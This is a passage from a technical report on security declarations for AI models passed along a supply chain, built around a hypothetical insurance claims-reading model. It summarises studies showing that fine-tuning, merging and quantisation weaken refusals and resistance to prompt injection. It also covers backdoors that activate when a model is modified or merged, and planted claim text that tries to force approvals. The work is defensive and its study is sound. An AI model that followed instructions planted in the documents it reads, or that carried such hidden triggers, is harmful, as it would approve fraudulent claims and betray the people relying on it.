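Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with two newer open models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained adapters on the same two collections, without any safety-related questions, and used five random seeds for each combination. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. The seed alone made a large difference. After four passes through Dolly, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The damage was much smaller when the team trained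 the model on its own answers to the same questions. New content therefore seems to cause the damage, rather than the mechanics of training, and an integrator that trains on its own claims is adding new content.

The size of the effect is hard to predict from the subject of the data. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with two medical fine-tunes of it. On a measure of unsafe responses, the original scored 1.6, a fine-tune called UltraMedical scored 61.2, and the other fine-tune scored 4.8. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical fine-tuning made models safer, while several other medical fine-tunes made them less safe. Differences between the tests may partly explain such contradictions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that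 conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge. Fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, and automated judges are unreliable on incoherent text.

Ordinary quality checks don't reveal the damage. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning on some specialised data, such as cybersecurity texts, but the models' scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The increase was small for harmless general data, at most 2.5 percentage points.

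For the claims reader, prompt injection matters more than refusals, because a dishonest claimant could plant instructions to approve a claim. Like refusal, resistance to injection comes from training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google fine-tuned Gemini on examples of ignoring planted instructions. Later training could plausibly weaken that resistance as it weakens refusals, but the direct evidence is poor. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) scored seven models for resistance to injection, from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure), before and after fine-tuning on cybersecurity data. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and even the least affected model fell from 0.88 to 0.40. However, that data deliberately included malicious examples, so the results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

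*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use, then tested whether it would leak confidential information as an agent. The leak rate rose from 4.6% to 15.5% with one dataset and to 7.3% with another. No attacker was involved, so these figures don't show how injection rates would change. An integrator that trains claims-reader-8b on another 5,000 claims has good reason to doubt the declared 1.2%, but no way to calculate the new rate.

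### Inherited weaknesses and merged models

Some weaknesses survive fine-tuning, which is why adversarial prompts developed on a base model tend to work on its fine-tunes. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) could predict from the pretrained model's internal states which prompts would carry over, so at least part of the weakness was present before fine-tuning.

Merged models inherit weaknesses too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs. Attacks developed on the shared base model also worked on the merged models, even though these still refused practically all direct harmful requests. A supplier who tested only direct requests would therefore have declared the merged models safe.

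Larger merges can also lose the refusals. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), merges of two to five models kept them, but with more than five they weakened or disappeared. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an attacker can also prepare a model that refuses harmful requests until it is merged. Every supplier in the chain could then truthfully report clean test results. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which averaging the weights of several models removed backdoors. Whoever merges the models can't tell which of these will happen without testing the result.

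### A 4-bit copy is a different model

Quantisation looks like the most innocent of the four changes because it adds no data and aims to preserve the model's behaviour. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals on the same prompts:

| Model | Test | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
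| Qwen2.5-3B | Continues a harmful reply after a forced compliant start | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Complies with jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both tests | – | No significant change |

The Llama copy wasn't simply safer, since it also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding error shifted the models in either direction, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the effect. The outcome therefore depends on how a particular tool rounds a particular model. A different 4-bit setting, Q4_K_M in the program llama.cpp, shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B. A declaration should name the tool, its version and the setting, because "quantised to 4 bits" is too vague.

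Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantised builds of six models. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while answer quality fell only slightly or improved. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Refusals changed by no more than 3 points in any Q4_K_M build, as scored by a language model, but one of the six Q4_K_M builds still failed Kadadekar's overall screening.

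Part of a measured change can come from the measuring tool. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When measurements were calibrated against human labels, 4-bit quantisation raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points. A program that counted refusals by keywords showed refusals falling by 4.7 points, even after correction for errors such as missing every refusal in which one family of models typed a curly apostrophe. If quantisation makes a model phrase its refusals differently, such a program reports a change in safety that hasn't happened. The insurance supplier's test avoids this problem because it records whether the verdict changed and ignores the wording.

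Abbas and colleagues also found that a common 8-bit quantisation method can give different answers depending on which other requests the server processes at the same time. Rearranging the requests changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantising the model did. Integrators who use this method should test the model under the load they expect in the product.

None of the three studies measured indirect prompt injection, and their largest model, at about 7 billion parameters, was smaller than the insurance model. Their results are therefore a reason to retest the insurance model, but they don't show how it will perform.

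### Which claims survive which change

| Claim | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Merging | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Carries over; add the new data | Carries over; add the adapter and the exact base file | Combine the lineages of all ingredients | Carries over; add tool, version and setting |
| Hashes and signatures | Renew | Keep for the base file; issue new ones for the adapter | Renew | Renew |
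| File formats, code, template, tokenizer | Recheck | Recheck both sets of files | Recheck; ingredients may differ | Recheck; the format often changes |
| Personal data in training | Carries over; add the new data | Carries over; add the new data | Combine from all ingredients | Carries over |
| Known weaknesses | Carry over until retested | Carry over until retested | Carry over from every ingredient until retested | Carry over until retested |
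| Attack success rates | Lapse until retested | Lapse until retested | Lapse until retested | Lapse until retested |
| Backdoor scans | Lapse | Lapse | Lapse | Lapse |

The table deliberately treats warnings and reassuring results differently. A fine-tune that inherits an outdated warning leads someone to run an unnecessary test, whereas if it inherits an outdated low attack success rate, the integrator may pay fraudulent claims.

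A lapsed result should stay in the record, attached to the hash of the model it describes. The integrator can use the old result as a baseline for the new test. If the product can switch an adapter off, the old results are still valid for the model without the adapter.

A backdoor scan is no longer valid after the model is changed, even harmlessly, because the change itself can be the trigger. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a tampered Llama 3.1 8B that behaved normally until the user modified it. Although the attack wasn't aimed at fine-tuning, in one version ordinary training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia text, activated the hidden behaviour in 93% of tests within 100 steps. Training on programming exercises barely activated it.

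Fine-tuning or quantising a model alters nearly all its weights, so the integrator can't point to an untouched part to which the old test result still applies. In software, when a programmer links version 4.1 of the PDF library into a new program, the faulty function is unchanged, so the finding about it still applies. For models, only the facts about origin still apply after the change. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose documenting these facts in signed and versioned records that link the weights to the data, code and configuration used to produce them. They add that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean "secure".

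A 4-bit copy is the same model made by a different process, so a closer comparison is a hardware part whose manufacturing process has changed. If a manufacturer moves a chip from a 40-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one, the design may perform the same function, but the HBOM lists a new process node and usually a new plant. A careful purchaser treats the chip as a new part and tests it again.

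### The insurance model at 4 bits

Suppose the integrator converts claims-reader-8b 2.1 with llama.cpp's Q4_K_M setting, producing a file of about 5 gigabytes. The base model, the 50,000 claims, their licences and the names and diagnoses in them don't change, so the integrator copies those entries from the old declaration and adds one for the conversion.

The file has a new hash. Its format has also changed from safetensors to GGUF, so the integrator has to check that the conversion copied the chat template correctly. The integrator also has to check the loader, which is now a different program and may have its own flaws.

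The supplier's warning about prompt injection, EXAMPLE-SUPPLIER-2026-003, still applies, but the rate of 12 in 1,000 doesn't. The integrator asks for the supplier's 20 wordings and runs each in the same 50 claims on both copies. Suppose the 4-bit copy approves 19 times, because 15 attacks that failed on the original now succeed and eight that succeeded now fail. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so the integrator can't conclude that quantisation made the model worse. The integrator should still declare 19 approvals, because that is the result for the file it runs.

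```json
{
  "subject": "claims-reader-8b-2.1-Q4_K_M.gguf",
  "sha256": "5fa2...",
  "issuedBy": "integrator",
  "madeFrom": {
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-supplier/claims-reader-8b@4f1c...",
    "weightsSha256": "9b0e..."
  },
  "change": {
    "type": "quantisation",
    "tool": "llama.cpp",
    "toolVersion": "example-build",
    "setting": "Q4_K_M"
  },
  "carriedOver": [
    "lineage", "licences", "personal data in claims-50k",
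    "EXAMPLE-SUPPLIER-2026-003"
  ],
  "rechecked": ["file format", "chat template", "tokenizer", "loader"],
  "retested": [{
    "attack": "indirect prompt injection in claim text",
    "trials": 1000,
    "successes": 19,
    "successesOnOriginal": 12
  }],
  "lapsed": ["Example Scanner 1.4, 2026-10-05"]
}
```

Whoever changes the weights issues the new declaration, even if the change took one command. When an integrator modifies a supplier's model, the integrator issues the declaration, because the supplier has never seen the new file and can't answer for it. Anyone merging models needs the declarations of all the source models. If any source model's lineage is missing, the merged model's lineage is incomplete.

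Third parties make many of the 4-bit copies that people run, as Kaya notes. If an integrator downloads one of these copies, the original supplier can't vouch for it and the uploader may not have tested it. It is usually safer for the integrator to convert the supplier's declared file, which takes little effort compared with testing. A supplier that knows its customers will quantise the model can save them work by releasing its own 4-bit build with test results for that build.

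### Hosted models that change under one name

An integrator that calls a hosted model never receives the weights, so it can't hash them. The provider can change the weights, the system prompt, the filters or the serving software without changing the model's name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, then withdrew it within four days. Users could not tell which version they had. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a researcher who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether the findings still applied.

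OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help users notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it over two months for six model names. None kept a stable enough fingerprint, not even the dated names, which customers choose because they expect a fixed version. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the serving configuration includes much more than the weights, but the customer can't rule it out.

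Customers can also monitor a model from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to them). These vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages several requests from each of two dates and computes

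S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two dates, and n is the number of tokens. To decide whether S is unusually large, the program shuffles the measurements between the dates many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives an S at least as large.

In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The team monitored 189 hosted endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found likely changes at several of them. One provider, Fireworks, had nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year.

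The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a change, which may be as harmless as new hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers alter their models' output through undocumented settings and default system prompts, so a difference from the expected output doesn't prove that the provider has substituted a cheaper model.

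Silent changes can protect customers, as when Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and customers didn't have to install anything. The supplier of a hosted model should therefore be free to make urgent fixes, but it should give each configuration its own identifier, state which one it tested and when, and tell customers when the identifier changes. If the supplier doesn't do this, the integrator should treat a declared attack success rate as valid only for the day of the test. The integrator can run the one-letter check every hour where the endpoint allows it, and repeat its own injection test after each alarm and at fixed intervals in between.

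## Signing the declaration and proving parts of it

A digital signature lets an integrator check who issued a declaration, and a hash inside the signed text lets the integrator check that the declaration belongs to the weights that came with it. The integrator also needs to know whether the declaration is true, which neither the signature nor the hash can show. A supplier can sign a false attack success rate, although the signature makes it harder for the supplier to deny the statement later.

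### Signing a folder of files

The insurance model is a folder containing the weights, tokenizer, chat template and configuration files. If the supplier signed each file separately, users could mix signed files from different releases, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). An attacker could pair the current weights with an old, faulty template, and every signature would still be valid.

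The Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) prevents this with one signature over a list of all the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. The supplier would sign the insurance model like this:

1. It puts the declaration in the folder with the other files and starts the signing tool.
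2. The tool hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists the file names and their hashes.
3. The supplier identifies itself. It can use a key or certificate that it already has, or log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. In the second case, a signing service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account.
4. The tool signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, `model.sig`. If the supplier used Sigstore, the tool also records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

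The integrator downloads the folder and the signature and runs:

```
model_signing verify claims-reader-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@supplier.example" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The tool first checks that the signature is valid and comes from that address. It then rehashes the files in the folder and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat tried this on one of IBM's Granite models. When it deleted a single configuration file and ran the check again, the tool reported a signature mismatch.

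The integrator has to know the right address beforehand. If it copies the address from the download page, an attacker who replaced the model could have replaced the address too, so the contract should state the address. The same applies to certificates. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from the same service as the model. An integrator should download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it.

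If someone steals a supplier's account and signs a model with it, the signature appears in the public log, but the supplier will notice only if it monitors the log. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a monitor for this purpose is still in development.

OMS has space for information about the model, but the tool doesn't fill it yet, so the supplier puts the declaration in the folder as an ordinary file. The supplier then has to sign the whole folder again after every new test. To avoid this, the supplier can sign the declaration separately in the format of in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which has one part for the hash of the item and another for claims about the item.

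### Old versions and unsigned files

A signature doesn't expire when the supplier withdraws a model. Suppose the supplier replaces version 2.1 because of the 40 claims with hidden instructions. An attacker who controls the download server can keep delivering version 2.1, and its signature will still be valid. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore proposes that the receiver's software check the model's name and version as well as the signer. The integrator still needs a way to learn that a newer version exists.

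The software should also refuse to start a model whose signature is missing, because anyone who can replace the weights can delete the signature. The check takes too little time to justify skipping it if the software hashes the files as they download. Kliukovkin measured downloads of 14 and 140 gigabytes and found that this added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing the files in a separate pass afterwards added 7% and 53%.

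Some suppliers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that people often change or add after signing. A signature over the whole release prevents that attack if the integrator checks the signature when the model runs. Such a signature wouldn't have stopped the attacker in Düzgün's study who replaced clean chat templates with malicious ones, because that attacker owned the repositories and could have signed the new templates.

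### Who signs models

NVIDIA says it has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Its signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta trained it. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype Google has tested on Kaggle, its model hub, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity.

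There seems to be no published count of models signed with OMS. The available figure is older and covers signed commits, which show who changed a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders couldn't easily check those signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. An integrator that wants signed models from smaller suppliers will probably have to ask for them.

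### Checking a conversion by repeating it

The supplier's signature doesn't cover the integrator's 4-bit copy, because the copy is a new file. The integrator can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who planted a backdoor during the conversion could also sign the result. Publishing the exact conversion settings is better, because anyone with the signed original can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes without trusting whoever did it first.

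Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything a third party would need to repeat the conversion, mainly because GGUF has no field for how the conversion program was built. Only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release.

Some of the files can be reproduced with more information. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate two files from each of four of the repositories, all from one publisher. Using only the published information, they matched one of the eight files. They matched seven after adding the precision of each weight matrix and a compiler setting that affects rounding.

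The compiler setting matters because some processors can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change the step size that the program chooses for a group of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Default builds on two kinds of processor produced different files from the same model for three of four quantisation settings. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined instruction, the files matched for all four settings, and the measured effect on the model's quality was negligible.

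The integrator should therefore add the processor type and compiler setting to its conversion record. If the tool used calibration data to identify the most important weights, the integrator should also keep the calibration file and record its hash. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one publisher's calibration file from the same text. None of the 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using their file for the conversion changed 141 of the model's 335 matrices.

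If the hashes don't match, a verifier can't safely assume that rounding caused the difference. In tests by Liu and Tsai, evenly spread tampering could pass as ordinary variation if it affected less than about 0.2% of the weights, which would be 16 million weights in the insurance model. Their statistics did not detect a targeted edit.

Matching hashes prove only that the conversion was done as declared. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become harmful once somebody quantises them, and repeating the declared conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

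### AIBoMGen: a platform that runs the training

An integrator can't check the fine-tuning in the same way. Training takes far more compute than conversion and often gives slightly different weights each time, and the integrator would need all 50,000 claims. The alternative is an attestation, in which someone other than the supplier records the training as it happens and signs the record.

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), runs the training itself and signs a record of it. The supplier uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings through a restricted interface, and can't run any code of its own. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the settings, the software environment and the logs. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, links the hashes in an in-toto record, writes a CycloneDX AIBOM and signs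 both documents with its own key. The supplier therefore can't later claim to have used a different dataset, because that dataset's hash won't match the recorded one.

The threat model covers four kinds of attack:

| Attack | Defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a harmful file | Safe loading, isolated containers, checks on the dataset's structure | Poisoned records in the correct format pass |
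| Interfering with the training | Fixed workflow, read-only containers with few privileges | An attacker breaks out of the container or finds a flaw in the interface |
| Changing the results afterwards | Hashes, signatures, restricted storage | Someone steals the signing key |
| Using someone else's access | Login through Microsoft's Azure | Someone steals an account, and the platform raises no alarm |

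Writing the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That was 2.9% of the shortest job and under 0.2% of the longest. But the experiments ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and AIBoMGen supports only TensorFlow models that classify or predict values from tables and images. It couldn't train the insurance model. Hashing a 16-gigabyte file would take longer, but probably not enough to matter, since Kliukovkin's separate pass over 14 gigabytes took about 13 seconds. The larger drawback is that suppliers have to give up their own training scripts.

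All of this depends on the platform's operator being honest. The operator could train on a different dataset from the one in the record, alter the weights before hashing them, or sign a record of training that never took place, and the integrator's checks of the hashes and signatures would still pass. Vandendriessche and colleagues treat the platform as a neutral third party and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. An integrator should at least find out who runs the platform and whether the operator earns anything from the sale.

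Even an honest platform doesn't check the data for malicious content. If 40 of the claims contained hidden instructions, the platform would still record the correct hash of the poisoned dataset.

### Chained claims and secure hardware

TAIBOM, the chain of signed records that Safronov and colleagues propose, needs no central platform because each party signs the record for its own step. An integrator can follow the chain from the weights to the data and check that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it. The integrator still has to trust the trainer's account of the training, because the trainer signs that account itself. For the insurance model, the chain would stop at open-base-8b unless its developer had also signed the base model's training data.

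If a flaw turns up in a training library, the integrator can use the links to search for models trained with it. Withdrawing a claim is harder. If the supplier discovers the 40 bad records after several firms have built on the dataset, somebody has to cancel every later record that depends on it, and Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure to future work. They also suggest signing only a sample of very large datasets, but a small sample gives weak protection. If the supplier signed a random 1% of the 50,000 claims and someone later altered 40 of the 50,000, the sample would include an altered claim only about a third of the time. Safronov and colleagues report no measurements of speed or model size.

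Other systems use hardware so that the integrator doesn't have to trust the operator of the machine. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or change. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. An integrator that knows the hash of a training program it trusts can check that this program ran, even on the supplier's own computer.

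| System | What it proves | Who or what vouches for it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | This dataset and these settings produced these weights | The platform's operator | Only fixed workflows; shown on small models |
| TAIBOM | Each party made its claim, and the files have not changed since | Each party for its own step | No independent view of the training |
| Atlas | Which steps produced the model, from data preparation to use | Intel's TDX enclaves and a public-style log of every step | Special hardware; no standard AIBOM format |
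| Laminator | Stated facts about a model's training, behaviour and statistical properties | An enclave | Special hardware; a format that other tools can't read |
| AICert | This configuration and dataset produced these weights | A security chip that records which software the machine started | Little information about what happened during the run |

In Atlas, as in TAIBOM, each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records (*Atlas*, 2025), but in Atlas the hardware protects the recording. AICert is the closest fit for the insurance supplier because it was built for fine-tuning with Axolotl, a common tool for language models, but the supplier would have to work inside AICert's ready-made container.

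Vandendriessche and colleagues describe all three hardware systems but object to their extra cost and to the dependence on particular suppliers. They also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves. An attacker who obtained an enclave's signing key could forge its attestations. Large models are trained mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to include these too, and only recent data-centre GPUs support that.

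### Proving that a test took place

The integrator can't rerun the injection test if the supplier won't hand over its attack texts, or its weights before a sale. An independent tester can help. It receives the weights, computes their hash, runs the test and signs the result. In the in-toto format, the statement might look like this, slightly shortened:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "claims-reader-8b/model.safetensors",
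    "digest": { "sha256": "9b0e..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "example-lab:injection-test/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "testProgramSha256": "d2b7...",
    "attackTextsSha256": "60fa...",
    "systemPromptSha256": "71ac...",
    "chatTemplateSha256": "c8f0...",
    "trials": 1000,
    "successes": 12,
    "runsPlanned": 1,
    "runsCompleted": 1
  }
}
```

The integrator compares the first hash with the hash of the file it received. If they match, the result applies to the weights in that file, and the integrator has to trust only the tester's honesty and competence.

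An enclave can take over most of the tester's role. The supplier encrypts the weights so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and a test organiser does the same with its attack texts, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with signed hashes of the program, the weights and the texts. This would suit organisers with private attack texts, such as Gray Swan. Someone the integrator trusts still has to read the test program, because the enclave would also run a badly written one.

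Neither kind of proof shows that the test was good. The 20 wordings may be weak, or the supplier may have trained the model to resist exactly those wordings. The supplier can also choose which results to publish. Suppose the true rate is 1.2% and the supplier has the test run 20 times, with fresh random choices each time. The best run would typically have about 6 successes by chance alone, and the supplier could publish it as a rate of 0.6% with a genuine attestation.

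To prevent this, the tester can announce each run in a public log before it starts and report every result. The last two fields in the example serve that purpose. The integrator should also ask who chose the attacks, and prefer a test whose texts the supplier had not seen.

### The strongest proof for each claim

| Claim | Strongest proof now available | What the integrator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
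| The supplier issued this declaration | A signature from an identity named in the contract | That nobody has stolen the supplier's key or account |
| The declaration belongs to these files | Hashes in the signed text, which the integrator recomputes | That the list includes every file the product uses |
| This is the current version | A signed version number and a check with the supplier | That the supplier announces withdrawals promptly |
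| The 4-bit copy comes from the declared weights | Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes | That the original weights and calibration data are harmless |
| The fine-tune was trained on this dataset | An attestation from a training platform or secure hardware | The platform's operator or the chip maker, and the contents of the dataset |
| The base model was trained on certain data | For most models, a signed statement from the developer at best | The developer |
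| The injection test gave 12 successes in 1,000 | The integrator's own rerun, or else a signed result from an independent tester or an enclave | That the attacks were strong and nobody left out worse results |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | None; a signed scan shows only what one scanner looked for | Everyone who could change the data or the weights |

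## What law and contracts require suppliers to disclose

Most of what belongs in a security declaration is still voluntary. As of October 2026, none of the main rules in the EU, the United States or India obliges the supplier of a model or dataset to give integrators a machine-readable account of how someone could attack it. Some rules require parts of one, and the EU's go furthest:

| EU rule | What it requires | Security content | Machine-readable | Applies from |
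|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation for firms that build on a general-purpose model | None by name | No | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | A written agreement between a component's supplier and the maker of a high-risk system | Whatever the maker needs to meet the Act's security rules | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM | A list of software components in the manufacturer's technical documentation | Names of components, but not their flaws | Yes | December 2027 |
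| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities to authorities, and warnings to users | Yes | Warnings to users, "where appropriate" | September 2026 |

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include most large language models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider of such a model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to firms that intend to build on the model. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

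The minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence, as well as the type, origin and curation of its training data. The list has no entry for vulnerabilities, attack tests or hashes. A provider that knew of a serious weakness would probably have to mention it as a limitation, but could do so in one vague sentence in a PDF.

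The provider must also document its testing process and evaluation results, but it has to give this documentation only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only when they ask. Integrators have no right to it under Article 53.

Open models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. A "community licence" that bars some users may not qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Providers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

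A firm that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The insurance supplier falls far below this threshold because its 50,000 claims, at 500 tokens each, come to 25 million tokens, while developers commonly train models of this size on trillions.

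The insurance integrator might therefore get no documentation under Article 53, because the base model's developer is exempt if its licence is open enough and the fine-tune's supplier isn't a provider. The most useful document left is the public summary of the base model's training data, which may fill in part of what the supplier marked as "unknown".

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that providers of older models have until 2027 to comply and that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

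### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Integrators have a stronger claim if their product is a "high-risk" system, such as one for selecting job applicants. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the maker of such a system and the supplier of a model or other component to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. These must be enough for the maker to comply with the Act.

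The Act addresses suppliers' security disclosures indirectly. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems to protect them against threats including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An integrator could argue that it can't do this without the supplier's test results and known vulnerabilities. The agreement must also reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a refusal to share injection results will be harder to defend once such tests are routine. The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the information. Article 25 mentions an electronic format only for the voluntary contract terms that the AI Office may publish.

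The claims reader is probably not high-risk. The Act's list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling claims. If a customer used the claims reader to help set health insurance prices, the customer would become the maker of a high-risk system, and the integrator would have to help it under paragraph 2. Since July 2026, that help explicitly includes telling the new maker about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. The integrator would clearly have to disclose the 19 wrongful approvals in 1,000 attempts. But it can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

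Open components are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but open general-purpose models are not. The developer of open-base-8b might therefore have no duty to provide documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with every maker of a high-risk system who downloads its weights, even though it may not know who they are.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes similar problems in longer supply chains. An integrator that reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company but often none with the model's developer or the owner of the data used to fine-tune it. An AI agent may call a web service whose operator doesn't know that it is now part of a high-risk system. An integrator that uses a cloud service should require the cloud company to obtain the developer's information and pass it on,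 because the cloud company can't share information it never received.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* includes Article 25 in this delay.

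### The Cyber Resilience Act and bare weights

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that firms sell in the EU, including components sold separately. As CISA notes, manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must use a common machine-readable format but needs to cover only the top-level dependencies, whereas CISA's baseline covers all of them. The claims reader's SBOM could therefore list the document toolkit and omit the faulty PDF library inside it. The manufacturer has to show the SBOM to authorities on request but doesn't have to show it to customers. This duty starts on 11 December 2027.

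The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. It must also tell affected users.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to cover prompt injection. If a claimant used a hidden instruction to get a false claim approved, the integrator would probably have to report it. The integrator wouldn't have to report a researcher's private demonstration, because no malicious actor would have used the weakness. Requiring a person to review every approval would count as a mitigation, so the lack of a complete fix wouldn't delay the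 final report indefinitely.

It is less clear whether the supplier of the weights has any duties. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". On a literal reading, this leaves out both a safetensors file and the 50,000 claims. Pickle files and chat templates contain code, so the same model could fall under the Act in one package and outside it in another. A regulator may well reject this distinction, but an integrator can't be sure of that. Models that developers release for free, outside any commercial activity, are exempt in any case.

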